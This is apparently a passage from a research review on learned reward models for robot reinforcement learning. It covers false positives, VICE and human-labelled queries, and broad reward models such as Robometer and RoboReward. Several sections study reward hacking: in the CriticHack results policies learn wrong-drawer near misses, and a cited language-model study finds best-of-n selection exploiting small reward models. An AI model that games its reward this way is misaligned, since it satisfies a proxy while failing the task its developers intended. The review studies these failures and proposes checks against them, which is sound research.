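Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested false negative and false positive rewards separately by randomly flipping some of the true rewards for a simulated arm that had to reach a position. The agent still learned with a very large share of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar asymmetry for agents that follow instructions. Agents with simulated false positive rewards did worse than agents with no instruction reward.

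*VLAW* (2026) applies this preference to a tuned generative VLM by counting an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. This threshold produced substantially fewer false positives than asking for a plain yes or no, though the comparison used only 40 labelled attempts.

Preferring few false positives is therefore sensible, but it has two limits. The first is that the agent needs some rewards to learn from. Demo2Reward's search left one detector with a true positive rate of 6.7%. If the agent succeeded in 1 of every 200 episodes, that detector would reward a real success about once in 3,000 episodes.

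The other limit is that a low average rate doesn't protect against a systematic error. If a policy succeeds in a fraction s of its episodes and the detector's errors are random, the average reward per episode is

average reward = FPR + s × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. More successes then always bring more reward, so random false positives slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

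Suppose all the second detector's false positives come from one near miss, the drawer left ajar, which the untrained policy rarely produces. A policy that learned to leave the drawer ajar every time would earn a reward in every episode, whereas one that always shut it would earn a reward in only 70%. The low false positive rate delays the agent's discovery of this error but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it.

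### Treating the policy's own states as failures

A classifier trained once, before the agent starts to practise, can't learn from the failures that practice produces. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, therefore kept retraining it. (They are a different team from FuRL's.) Their method, VICE, starts with examples of success and repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts, and the method records the states it visits.
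2. A classifier learns to distinguish the success examples from the recorded states.
3. The policy trains on a reward derived from the classifier.

If the policy starts to exploit a state, that state soon appears often among the negatives and its score falls. Nobody has to label failures. For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier once, using states from a random policy as negatives. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

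| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking to a position on four legs | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with an arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, so the fixed classifier barely helped. VICE beat the true success signal on two tasks, probably because its reward rises gradually, while the true signal stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal. But VICE needed hundreds or thousands of examples, far more than few-shot adaptation allows. It also changes the classifier's formula to account for how likely the policy was to take each action, so the new negatives may not explain the whole gain.

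A problem arises when the policy begins to succeed, because its successes also count as negatives. For a simple classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, the ideal output for a state is

output = e / (e + p)

where e is how common the state is among the success examples and p is how common it is among the policy's states. A near miss that never appears in the examples gets 0, and a success equally common in both sets gets 0.5. If the examples show a shut drawer with the arm in ten different positions, and the policy always ends in the same one, that state gets only 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. The classifier can therefore give a low score to a policy that succeeds every time.

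With few examples, the classifier can also separate the two sets by something irrelevant, such as the light on the day of the demonstrations. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe this as the opposite of exploitation, since the reward stays low whatever the agent does. They treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes the part of the loss that concerns failures as

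failure loss = mean over unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] − η × mean over successes[−log(1 − R)]

Here R is the predicted probability of success and η is the share of successes in the mixture. The first term lowers the score of every unlabelled state, including the hidden successes, and the second cancels this effect for states that resemble the known successes. The user has to guess η. The paper sets it to 0.5, but the true value is about 0.005 for a policy that succeeds in 1 episode in 200.

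### Asking a person about the highest scores

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number of examples by asking a person for labels while the robot practiced. At fixed intervals, their system picks the state seen since the last query with the highest predicted probability of success and asks the person whether it shows the task complete.

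This rule works because the agent seeks high scores, so the false positives that matter are among the high-scoring states. If 1 state in 1,000 is a high-scoring near miss, a random sample of 25 states to label has only about a 2.5% chance of including one. Singh and colleagues also tried asking for labels on the states with the most uncertain predictions, as is common in other work, but found that this didn't work very well.

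They tested the rule on a real robot arm with 80 images of success per task. The table shows success over ten trials.

| Task | Labels during practice | Fixed classifier | Labels only | VICE only | VICE and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

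The "VICE" columns use a version of VICE that Singh and colleagues adapted to learn from less practice. Training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. For the mug task, the person labelled 25 of about 6,200 states.

When the two methods are combined, only the "yes" answers change the data, because every visited state already counts as a negative. Each "yes" adds one of the robot's own successes to the examples, which helps correct the bias against successful policies. With labels alone, the "no" answers also matter.

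These are among the most encouraging results for small amounts of supervision, since 105 to 155 labelled images per task were enough. But the classifiers were small networks trained without a pretrained encoder, and ten trials are too few to measure differences precisely. Pretraining might reduce the number of labels needed, but the experiments don't test this.

### Exploitation can increase while success rises

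Exploitation is easy to miss when the agent is also getting better at the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different team from MVR's) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using existing reward models as released. They used the simulator's state to count wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer without completing the task. They also ran some of the resulting policies on a real robot arm without further training.

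| Training reward | Simulation: success / wrong drawer | Real robot: success / wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% / 14.1% | 10.8% / 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% / 25.0% | 17.5% / 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% / 25.7% | – |
| True task completion | 31.1% / 15.7% | 20.0% / 10.0% |

With Robometer as the reward, success rose in both settings, but so did wrong-drawer failures, which nearly tripled on the real robot. A developer watching only the success rate would have missed this. Training on true task completion also raised success, with little change in these failures, so the learned reward was responsible for the increase.

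Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. On the starting policy's attempts, its ROC-AUC was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539, close to chance, for successes against wrong-drawer failures. These failures made up about 17% of all failures, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The other failures mostly made little progress and were easy to recognise, and their number hid the weakness.

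Luo and colleagues explain the growth in failures with a standard result. Suppose training maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far behaviour has changed. Under the best policy, each episode's probability is then its starting probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the episodes it competes with.

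For the drawer, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all episodes, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If we give every episode the average score of its type and set β to 0.5, success rises from 17.2% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14.1% to about 23%, while the other failures become less common. A reward that scores success highest can therefore still make a particular failure more common.

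Luo and colleagues also used the rule to correctly predict results in a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a decoy cube. Before training, they picked which of three arrangements would make Robometer reinforce stacking the decoy. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and fell to zero in the other two.

The earlier *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) reports no reward hacking within its training budget when agents trained only on a VLM's reward. However, it checked for hacking by looking for a fall in the true reward while the VLM's reward kept rising. That test would also have missed the wrong-drawer failures, since the true success rate rose.

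Agents also exploit rewards trained on large robot datasets, such as Robometer and RoboReward-8B. *CriticHack* doesn't show whether tuning on a few demonstrations would help. Demonstrations of opening the middle drawer contain no examples of opening the wrong one, so there is little reason to expect tuning on them alone to teach the reward model the difference.

### Does less training data make exploitation worse?

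The most direct evidence on data size comes from language models, so it is only an analogy for robots. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of answers. They used a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth, to label the better answer in each pair. They then used each small model to choose the best of n answers, for increasing values of n.

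In some cases, the true quality of the chosen answer rose at first and then fell while its score kept rising. Khalaf and colleagues found this pattern "more apparent" in models trained on less data. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that a model trained on fewer examples has errors that vary more sharply between inputs.

Reward hacking that is "more apparent" isn't necessarily more harmful. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking as a peak in quality followed by a fall, and they suggest that with more data quality may fall from the start, leaving no peak. Their smallest dataset was also far larger than 50 demonstrations, and they chose among answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy. The finding gives some reason to expect more exploitation of rewards trained on little data, but we can't estimate from it how much more.

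### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence against this exploitation is to add failures to the reward's training data as negatives. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier on labelled outcomes for the drawer task. Training the agent on the classifier's output raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Their labels came from the simulator. On a real robot, treating all the policy's states as negatives avoids labelling but risks penalising successes.

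Periodic relabelling limits that risk, as the mug and bookshelf results show. But a person has to be available during training, and each query covers only one state. A policy can exploit a new error until the next query reveals it. The labels also cover only what the camera shows, so an object hidden behind the arm can mislead both the person and the model.

**Ensembles** combine several reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree. If five models score an unfamiliar state 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, using the lowest score reduces the reward from an average of 0.52 to 0.2. But disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. If all five use an encoder whose output barely changes over the last finger's width of a drawer's travel, they may all score the near miss above 0.9.

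There is also less evidence for reward ensembles on robots. The ensembles that Wan and colleagues discuss predict how the robot's surroundings will change, and methods such as MOPO penalise imagined episodes where the predictions are uncertain. Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among defences for language models that have had varying success and require more computation.

**Keeping a sparse true reward**, perhaps from a sensor on the drawer, can ensure that real success gets more reward than any near miss, provided the learned reward is small enough. The agent can still get stuck near the goal, as some of FuRL's agents did. If a reliable sensor is available, the encoder is needed only for guidance.

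**Limiting how far the agent departs from demonstrations** keeps it closer to states where a tuned reward should be accurate. RoboFuME's behaviour got worse without such a limit. But the limit also restricts improvement and can't remove failures the starting policy already produces. With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed their growth.

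In a simulator, changing the images the reward model scores can work better. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each image with all objects not named in the instruction back in their starting positions, then scored the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then received little reward, and training raised success to about 31%, with wrong-drawer failures at about 16%. On the real robot, the resulting policies had 18.3% success and 10.8% wrong-drawer failures. A simpler rule, which removed the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts sometimes nudged the other drawers.

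### Checking a reward with few examples

A useful check starts by splitting the data by episode. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if an episode has frames in both the training and test sets, the test mostly measures memorization. All frames and clips from one episode should go in the same set. Episodes used to choose a prompt, a threshold or a stopping point shouldn't count as test data.

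The number of episodes also limits what the test can show. If a detector gives no false positives in n independent failures, the highest false positive rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed episodes with no false positive | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

Twenty failed episodes without a false positive are weak evidence that a detector is reliable, because its false positive rate could still be as high as 13.9% (the 95% upper limit). If 1 episode in 200 succeeds, a detector with that false positive rate and a true positive rate of 90% would give only about 3% of its rewards to real successes. If each of the 20 episodes had 50 frames, treating the frames as independent would wrongly lower the limit to 0.3%. Even if all 40 of *VLAW*'s labelled attempts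 had been failures with no false positives, the limit would have been 7.2%.

These limits apply only to failures like those in the test. Testing on six hundred episodes in which the arm never touches the drawer doesn't show how the reward scores a drawer left ajar. The test set should include near misses, actions on the wrong object, and attempts that undo an earlier success. A person can stage many of these by hand, for example by leaving the drawer slightly open and moving the arm away. Researchers should report results for each kind of failure separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one.

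Staged failures can still miss what the agent will discover, so the test should also use the policy's own attempts. Luo and colleagues propose a check before training:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Reject or repair the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

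For the drawer, the check compares the scores of wrong-object failures with those of all attempts; for the cubes, it compares them with those of correct stacks, because the policy chooses between two positions. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, although two of the predictions were made after training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On videos from the real robot, the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts, so the check would have given a clear warning.

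A smaller check can miss a rare failure. If the starting policy opens the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, as it did on the real robot, 35 attempts give about a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once. If it does so in 1% of attempts, 299 attempts are needed for the same chance.

The starting policy may also never produce the failure that later becomes a problem. Repeating the check on a partly trained policy helps, because training has already shifted its attempts towards high rewards. The attempts with the highest rewards are the most informative to label, for the same reason that Singh and colleagues chose them for their queries. Labelling these attempts helps find errors, but estimating the overall false positive rate requires a separate random sample of failures.

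## Do reward models trained on large robot datasets remove the need for few-shot tuning?

Reward models trained on large robot datasets remove the need for few-shot tuning in some settings, but not in general. Since 2025, several groups have trained such models on recordings of many robots and tasks, so that others can use them as released or adapt them with a few examples. One of these models raised a real robot's success rate on a task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, without any new examples to tune the reward model. But in an unfamiliar simulator, such models have brought little or no improvement.

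### What "zero-shot" means after training on robots

CLIP, VIP and LIV were not trained on robot data, so using them on a robot without fine-tuning meant applying them to images very different from their training data. For a model trained on data from many robots, "zero-shot" can mean anything from a new instruction in a familiar setting to a new robot in a new room.

*RoboReward* splits its data by task description, so no test description appears in training. But it notes that most recordings in one source dataset may come from a single scene, so a test video can show the same robot, table and camera as the training videos. The split is a fair test of new tasks, but it isn't strict zero-shot use, because the model has already learned from in-domain data.

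Other tests are stricter. *Robometer* uses 976 new episodes recorded at three institutions, and *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses ManiSkill3, a simulator absent from its training data. By contrast, ReWiND (Zhang and colleagues) includes demonstrations from the test scene by design.

| Model | Training data | What was new in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | About 356,000 episodes from other robots and 100 demonstrations from the test scene | Movements and instructions |
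| RoboReward | 45,072 scored videos | Task descriptions |
| Robometer | Over a million episodes, from 21 types of robot and from people | Scenes and camera angles, and three of the six types of robot or hand |
| Large Reward Models | A balanced sample from 24 datasets | The simulator |

### Labels from time, and videos played backwards

The easiest way to label a demonstration is by time. If a video has T images, image t gets a progress label of t/T, so the halfway image gets 0.5. This needs no human labeling, but successful demonstrations contain no examples of failure.

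Wu and colleagues get their training signal only from the order of images in time. They take 11 images from each episode and train one model to estimate progress, one to classify whether the task is complete, and one to pick which of two images is closer to the goal. The negatives are earlier images, so the models learn about unfinished states but not failed attempts.

ReWiND adds the rewound videos described earlier. Suppose a demonstration has ten images, and the training video plays forward to the sixth and then back by three. The progress labels are

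0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3

Rewinding changes the order of the images, but each keeps its label from the original video. A model that scores one image at a time would therefore learn nothing extra, while one that reads a sequence learns not to predict progress by counting images.

Zhang and colleagues found that letting a reward model count images can make it worse at recognising failure. ReWiND normally marks only the position of the first image. When they marked the position of every image, the rank correlation with time on successful videos of new tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the rank correlation across failures, near misses and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

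However, neither shortening nor rewinding a video can produce a near miss such as the drawer left ajar. Another common way to create negative examples is to pair a video with the instruction for a different task and set its progress to zero, but this can't produce near misses either.

### Comparing whole attempts

Real failures can include near misses, but they are hard to label with a percentage of task progress. If a robot carries a cup halfway, drops it and picks it up again, its progress at each moment is debatable. It is much easier to say that the attempt was worse than one that finished the task.

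Robometer therefore also learns to pick the better of two videos, using the same cross-entropy loss as a success classifier. It takes eight images from each video, so it can't use video length to choose.

The pairs come from real successes and failures, videos of different tasks, and forward and rewound versions of the same video. The model also learns progress from time labels and has a separate output for success.

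*Robometer* measures how much each part helps by having the model rank failed, poor and successful attempts at the same task. It scores the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | Correlation with time on successes | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
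| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation with time barely changed. Comparisons helped even without real failures, which suggests that a model can learn something about real failures from artificial negatives.

*SPUR* also combines a fine-tuned VLM, progress labels, rewound videos, and comparisons with mismatched and rewound videos. It reports that each part improved the reward on unfamiliar tasks in LIBERO and Meta-World. This supports the general approach, although both test sets are simulated.

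The evidence from *RoboReward* is less clear. Its model scores a whole video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and its negative examples come mostly from swapped instructions and shortened videos. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average error, in points on this scale. RoboArena is the part of the test with naturally occurring failures.

| Training | Whole test | RoboArena |
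|---|---|---|
| None (untuned Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successes from other datasets | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With swapped instructions added | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| With shortened videos added too | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial negatives made the model worse on the full test, probably because it learned to give high scores to almost everything from datasets other than RoboArena. Adding artificial negatives brought large gains on those datasets but no improvement on RoboArena. The same procedure produced both the artificial negatives and the test failures in those datasets, so the overall score may overstate how well the method recognises failures that robots really produce.

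### Stage labels for long tasks

Time is a poor measure of progress when a task can take one minute or three. In T-shirt folding, the flattening stage varies so much that the same flat shirt could get a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*, solve this by having people mark where each stage begins and ends. (They are a different team from the one that studied compact robot policies.) The label for an image in stage k is

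progress = P + a × τ

Here, a is the average share of time that stage k takes across demonstrations, P is the total share of the stages before it, and τ is the fraction of the current stage that has passed. Suppose grasping takes 10% of the time on average, flattening 50% and folding 40%. An image halfway through folding then gets a value of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, however long flattening took in that demonstration.

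Stage labels correct the noise but don't provide examples of failure, and Chen and colleagues excluded demonstrations with serious mistakes. They created negative examples by rewinding demonstrations instead. They tested the model on 36 real folding attempts, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 35 correctly, compared with 30 when trained without rewinding. The two versions had almost the same error on held-out demonstrations.

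### Comparisons with untuned models

*Robometer* compares several reward models on its new recordings. None of them had trained on these episodes.

| Model | Robot reward training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | None | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | None | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 8 billion parameters | About 100,000 episodes | 0.80 | 0.45 |
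| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 45,072 videos | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | Over a million episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The models trained on robot data did much better than the untuned ones. Robometer had a τ of 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own, so its method and its larger dataset both seem to matter. RoboReward is at some disadvantage because it gives only five different scores, and tied pairs add nothing to τ.

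These results are hard to reconcile with TOPReward's own test, in which the untuned Qwen3-VL model separated successes from failures slightly better than Robometer did. The two tests used different recordings and measures, and in each one the developers' own method did better. Neither test therefore shows whether robot training is necessary.

The lead over untuned models is smaller elsewhere. On its own test, the larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665 levels, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.892 for the untuned version of the same VLM. General-purpose models have improved since that version of GPT-5 mini, so the lead may already be gone. RoboReward's accuracy was also uneven, with an average error of 1.394 levels on recordings of one two-armed robot.

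Wu and colleagues found modest gains too. Their training lowered the error in estimated progress from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised accuracy in judging task completion only from 69.23% to 69.38%. An error of 0.302 is still high, since always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 0.27 if the test images are spread evenly over the 11 progress levels. However, a constant answer would be useless as a reward, while the model's scores agreed fairly well with the simulator's own signals in a separate test (ROC-AUC of 0.874). The low accuracy may partly reflect the time labels, since a single image often doesn't show how much of the video has passed.

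### Policies trained with broad reward models

Better scores matter only if they help robots learn. *RoboReward* reports fine-tuning a policy on a real arm for two tasks in settings the reward model hadn't seen. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Reward at the end of each attempt | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
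| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward achieved much of the gain that human judgement did, without anyone labelling attempts. However, the comparison doesn't include the untuned version of the same VLM, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward training.

The 85% result comes from *Robometer*, where the model provided the reward and decided when each attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With the smaller RoboReward model, the rate reached 55% on the first task and stayed at 20% on the second. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Despite its better results here, Robometer made a similar mistake with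 the cabinet drawers in *CriticHack*.

Wu and colleagues used their progress model to select training data. They recorded 60 attempts by the starting policy at each of four real tasks, scored them with the model, and continued cloning on the better ones. Average success rose from 34% to 65%, with gains on all four tasks. With scores from the untuned VLM, the average rose to 48%, but results varied widely by task. Success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, while success at pulling out a tissue rose from 8% to 95%, higher than with the progress model. They didn't test cloning on all 60 attempts per task without selection, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data alone.

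ReWiND's policies also did well, but with help from in-domain data. Zhang and colleagues trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks, then tested on eight new ones. After 100,000 steps of practice, the policies typically succeeded 79% of the time, about twice as often as those trained with the best competing reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Three of the five differed from the training tasks in clutter, movement or wording.

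In both experiments, the reward included a bonus for true success, which a person provided on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues couldn't detect success with a threshold on the model's output instead, because the range of scores varied between new tasks. So the method needs no demonstrations of the new task, but it still needs in-domain labels.

### Results in an unfamiliar simulator

The clearest contrary evidence comes from the ManiSkill3 experiments by Wu and colleagues. They started with a policy that succeeded in about 56% of attempts and trained it for roughly 768,000 steps with each reward.

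| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL, judging completion | 57.6% ± 2.5 |
| Robometer | 57.4% ± 1.2 |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL, estimating progress | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
| TOPReward | 51.1% ± 1.6 |

Training with RoboReward left the policy slightly worse than before, and Robometer did no better than an untuned VLM that judged only whether the task was complete. On these tasks, training reward models on robot data brought little or no reliable benefit.

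The test has several weaknesses, though. Even the true reward added only 5 points, so there was little room to show a benefit. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the ranges reflect only repeated evaluations of the result, so RoboReward's fall of about 2 points could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues asked every model for a score every ten steps, whereas RoboReward is designed to judge an attempt at its end. Wu and colleagues' own model again had the best score.

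Still, RoboReward also had no meaningful success in the Meta-World tests reported in the Demo2Reward paper. Both simulators look quite different from the real camera images of tables that make up most of RoboReward's training data. The failure may be specific to simulated images, but a user with an unusual camera or workspace could face a similar problem.

### Adapting a broad model to one task

Users can still tune a broad model that works poorly in a new setting. The *Robometer* experiment mentioned earlier did this with RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections. Tuning the whole model raised its τ on this dataset from 0.44 to 0.80, which corresponds to an increase from about 72% of pairs in the right order to about 90%. The ordinary Qwen3-VL, tuned in the same way, reached only 0.10.

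The comparison suggests that broad training makes later tuning far more effective. But part of the difference may come from the output layers that Robometer adds to Qwen3-VL, which were already trained in Robometer, while the ordinary VLM had to learn them from the new dataset. The experiment also used far more than a handful of examples, and it measured performance only on RoboFAC, so any loss on other tasks is unknown.

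Robo-Dopamine comes closer to few-shot adaptation because it is tuned on a single demonstration of each task. According to *Robometer*, it also needs a goal image. In the comparison above, the broad model had neither and still reached a τ of 0.45, close to RoboReward's. We can't tell from this result how much the single demonstration adds, or whether the tuning hurts performance on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach and build a specialised model for each task on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. For folding, they used 200 recordings with detailed stage labels and 500 with coarser ones, and held out a tenth of each for testing. When trained only on the detailed set, the model put 20 of the 36 real attempts in the right group. They attribute this to the set's lack of variety. Even nearly 200 demonstrations from the robot's own setting may therefore be too few for a long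 task with soft objects.

The full model was worth the effort for this task. Chen and colleagues used it to give more weight to actions that made progress in 200 hours of demonstrations, then trained a cloning policy. The robot folded a flat shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With ordinary cloning on the same recordings, it succeeded in 1 and 0 trials, respectively, and with weighting by a ReWiND model, in 6 and 3. Chen and colleagues collected and labelled separate data for a second task, unloading dishes. The two models weren't meant to be general, and the results don't show whether either could help with the other's task. Wu and colleagues cite a multi-task successor, SARM2, among concurrent work on stage-aware rewards.

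Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to use a few demonstrations: it searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. *Robometer* points out that most such methods need new expert demonstrations whenever the task changes. A multi-task version can learn what different tasks have in common and then infer a new task's reward from a few examples. In principle, this lowers the number of demonstrations per task, but only for tasks that resemble the earlier ones.

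### Fewer examples, or a larger domain?

Broad training seems to do both. The most direct way to measure how much it reduces the need for in-domain examples would be to tune an ordinary VLM and a broadly trained one on increasing numbers of examples, and see how many each needs to reach the same quality. The RoboFAC experiment tests each model at one dataset size, about 11,000 episodes. There is no comparable result for 5, 20 or 50 demonstrations.

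ReWiND's experiments give a rough idea of what each kind of data contributes. The table compares the earlier test, which left out the 100 demonstrations from the test scene, with one that left out the 356,000 episodes from other robots. The figures are rank correlations in Meta-World.

| Training data | Successful videos of new tasks | Failures, near misses and successes | Reworded instructions |
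|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Without the other robots | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Without the test scene | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The 356,000 episodes from elsewhere helped with new tasks and new wordings, but they were far less useful for telling failure from success than the 100 demonstrations from the right scene, which were essential. If this held for every model, broad training would never replace in-domain examples.

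But whether training on a large robot dataset is enough depends on the model. *Robometer* reports training a ReWiND model, which has a small network, on its million episodes. That model's τ on the new recordings was only 0.01, whereas Robometer, which starts from a pretrained VLM, reached 0.64. A broad model can therefore rank failures in a new scene without in-domain examples, but it apparently needs both general visual knowledge and varied robot data.

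For common robots doing short tasks on a table, training a reward model on a large robot dataset can remove the need for in-domain examples. Outside that range, tuning is still needed. Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND on a successful demonstration in which a two-armed robot picked up a sponge, passed it to its other hand and scrubbed a plate, and the reward tracked the robot's progress poorly. They suspect the causes were a lack of two-armed robots in the large dataset, a hidden sponge and a poor camera angle. The dataset did contain similar instructions, so matching a task's wording to the training data isn't enough to predict whether the reward will work.
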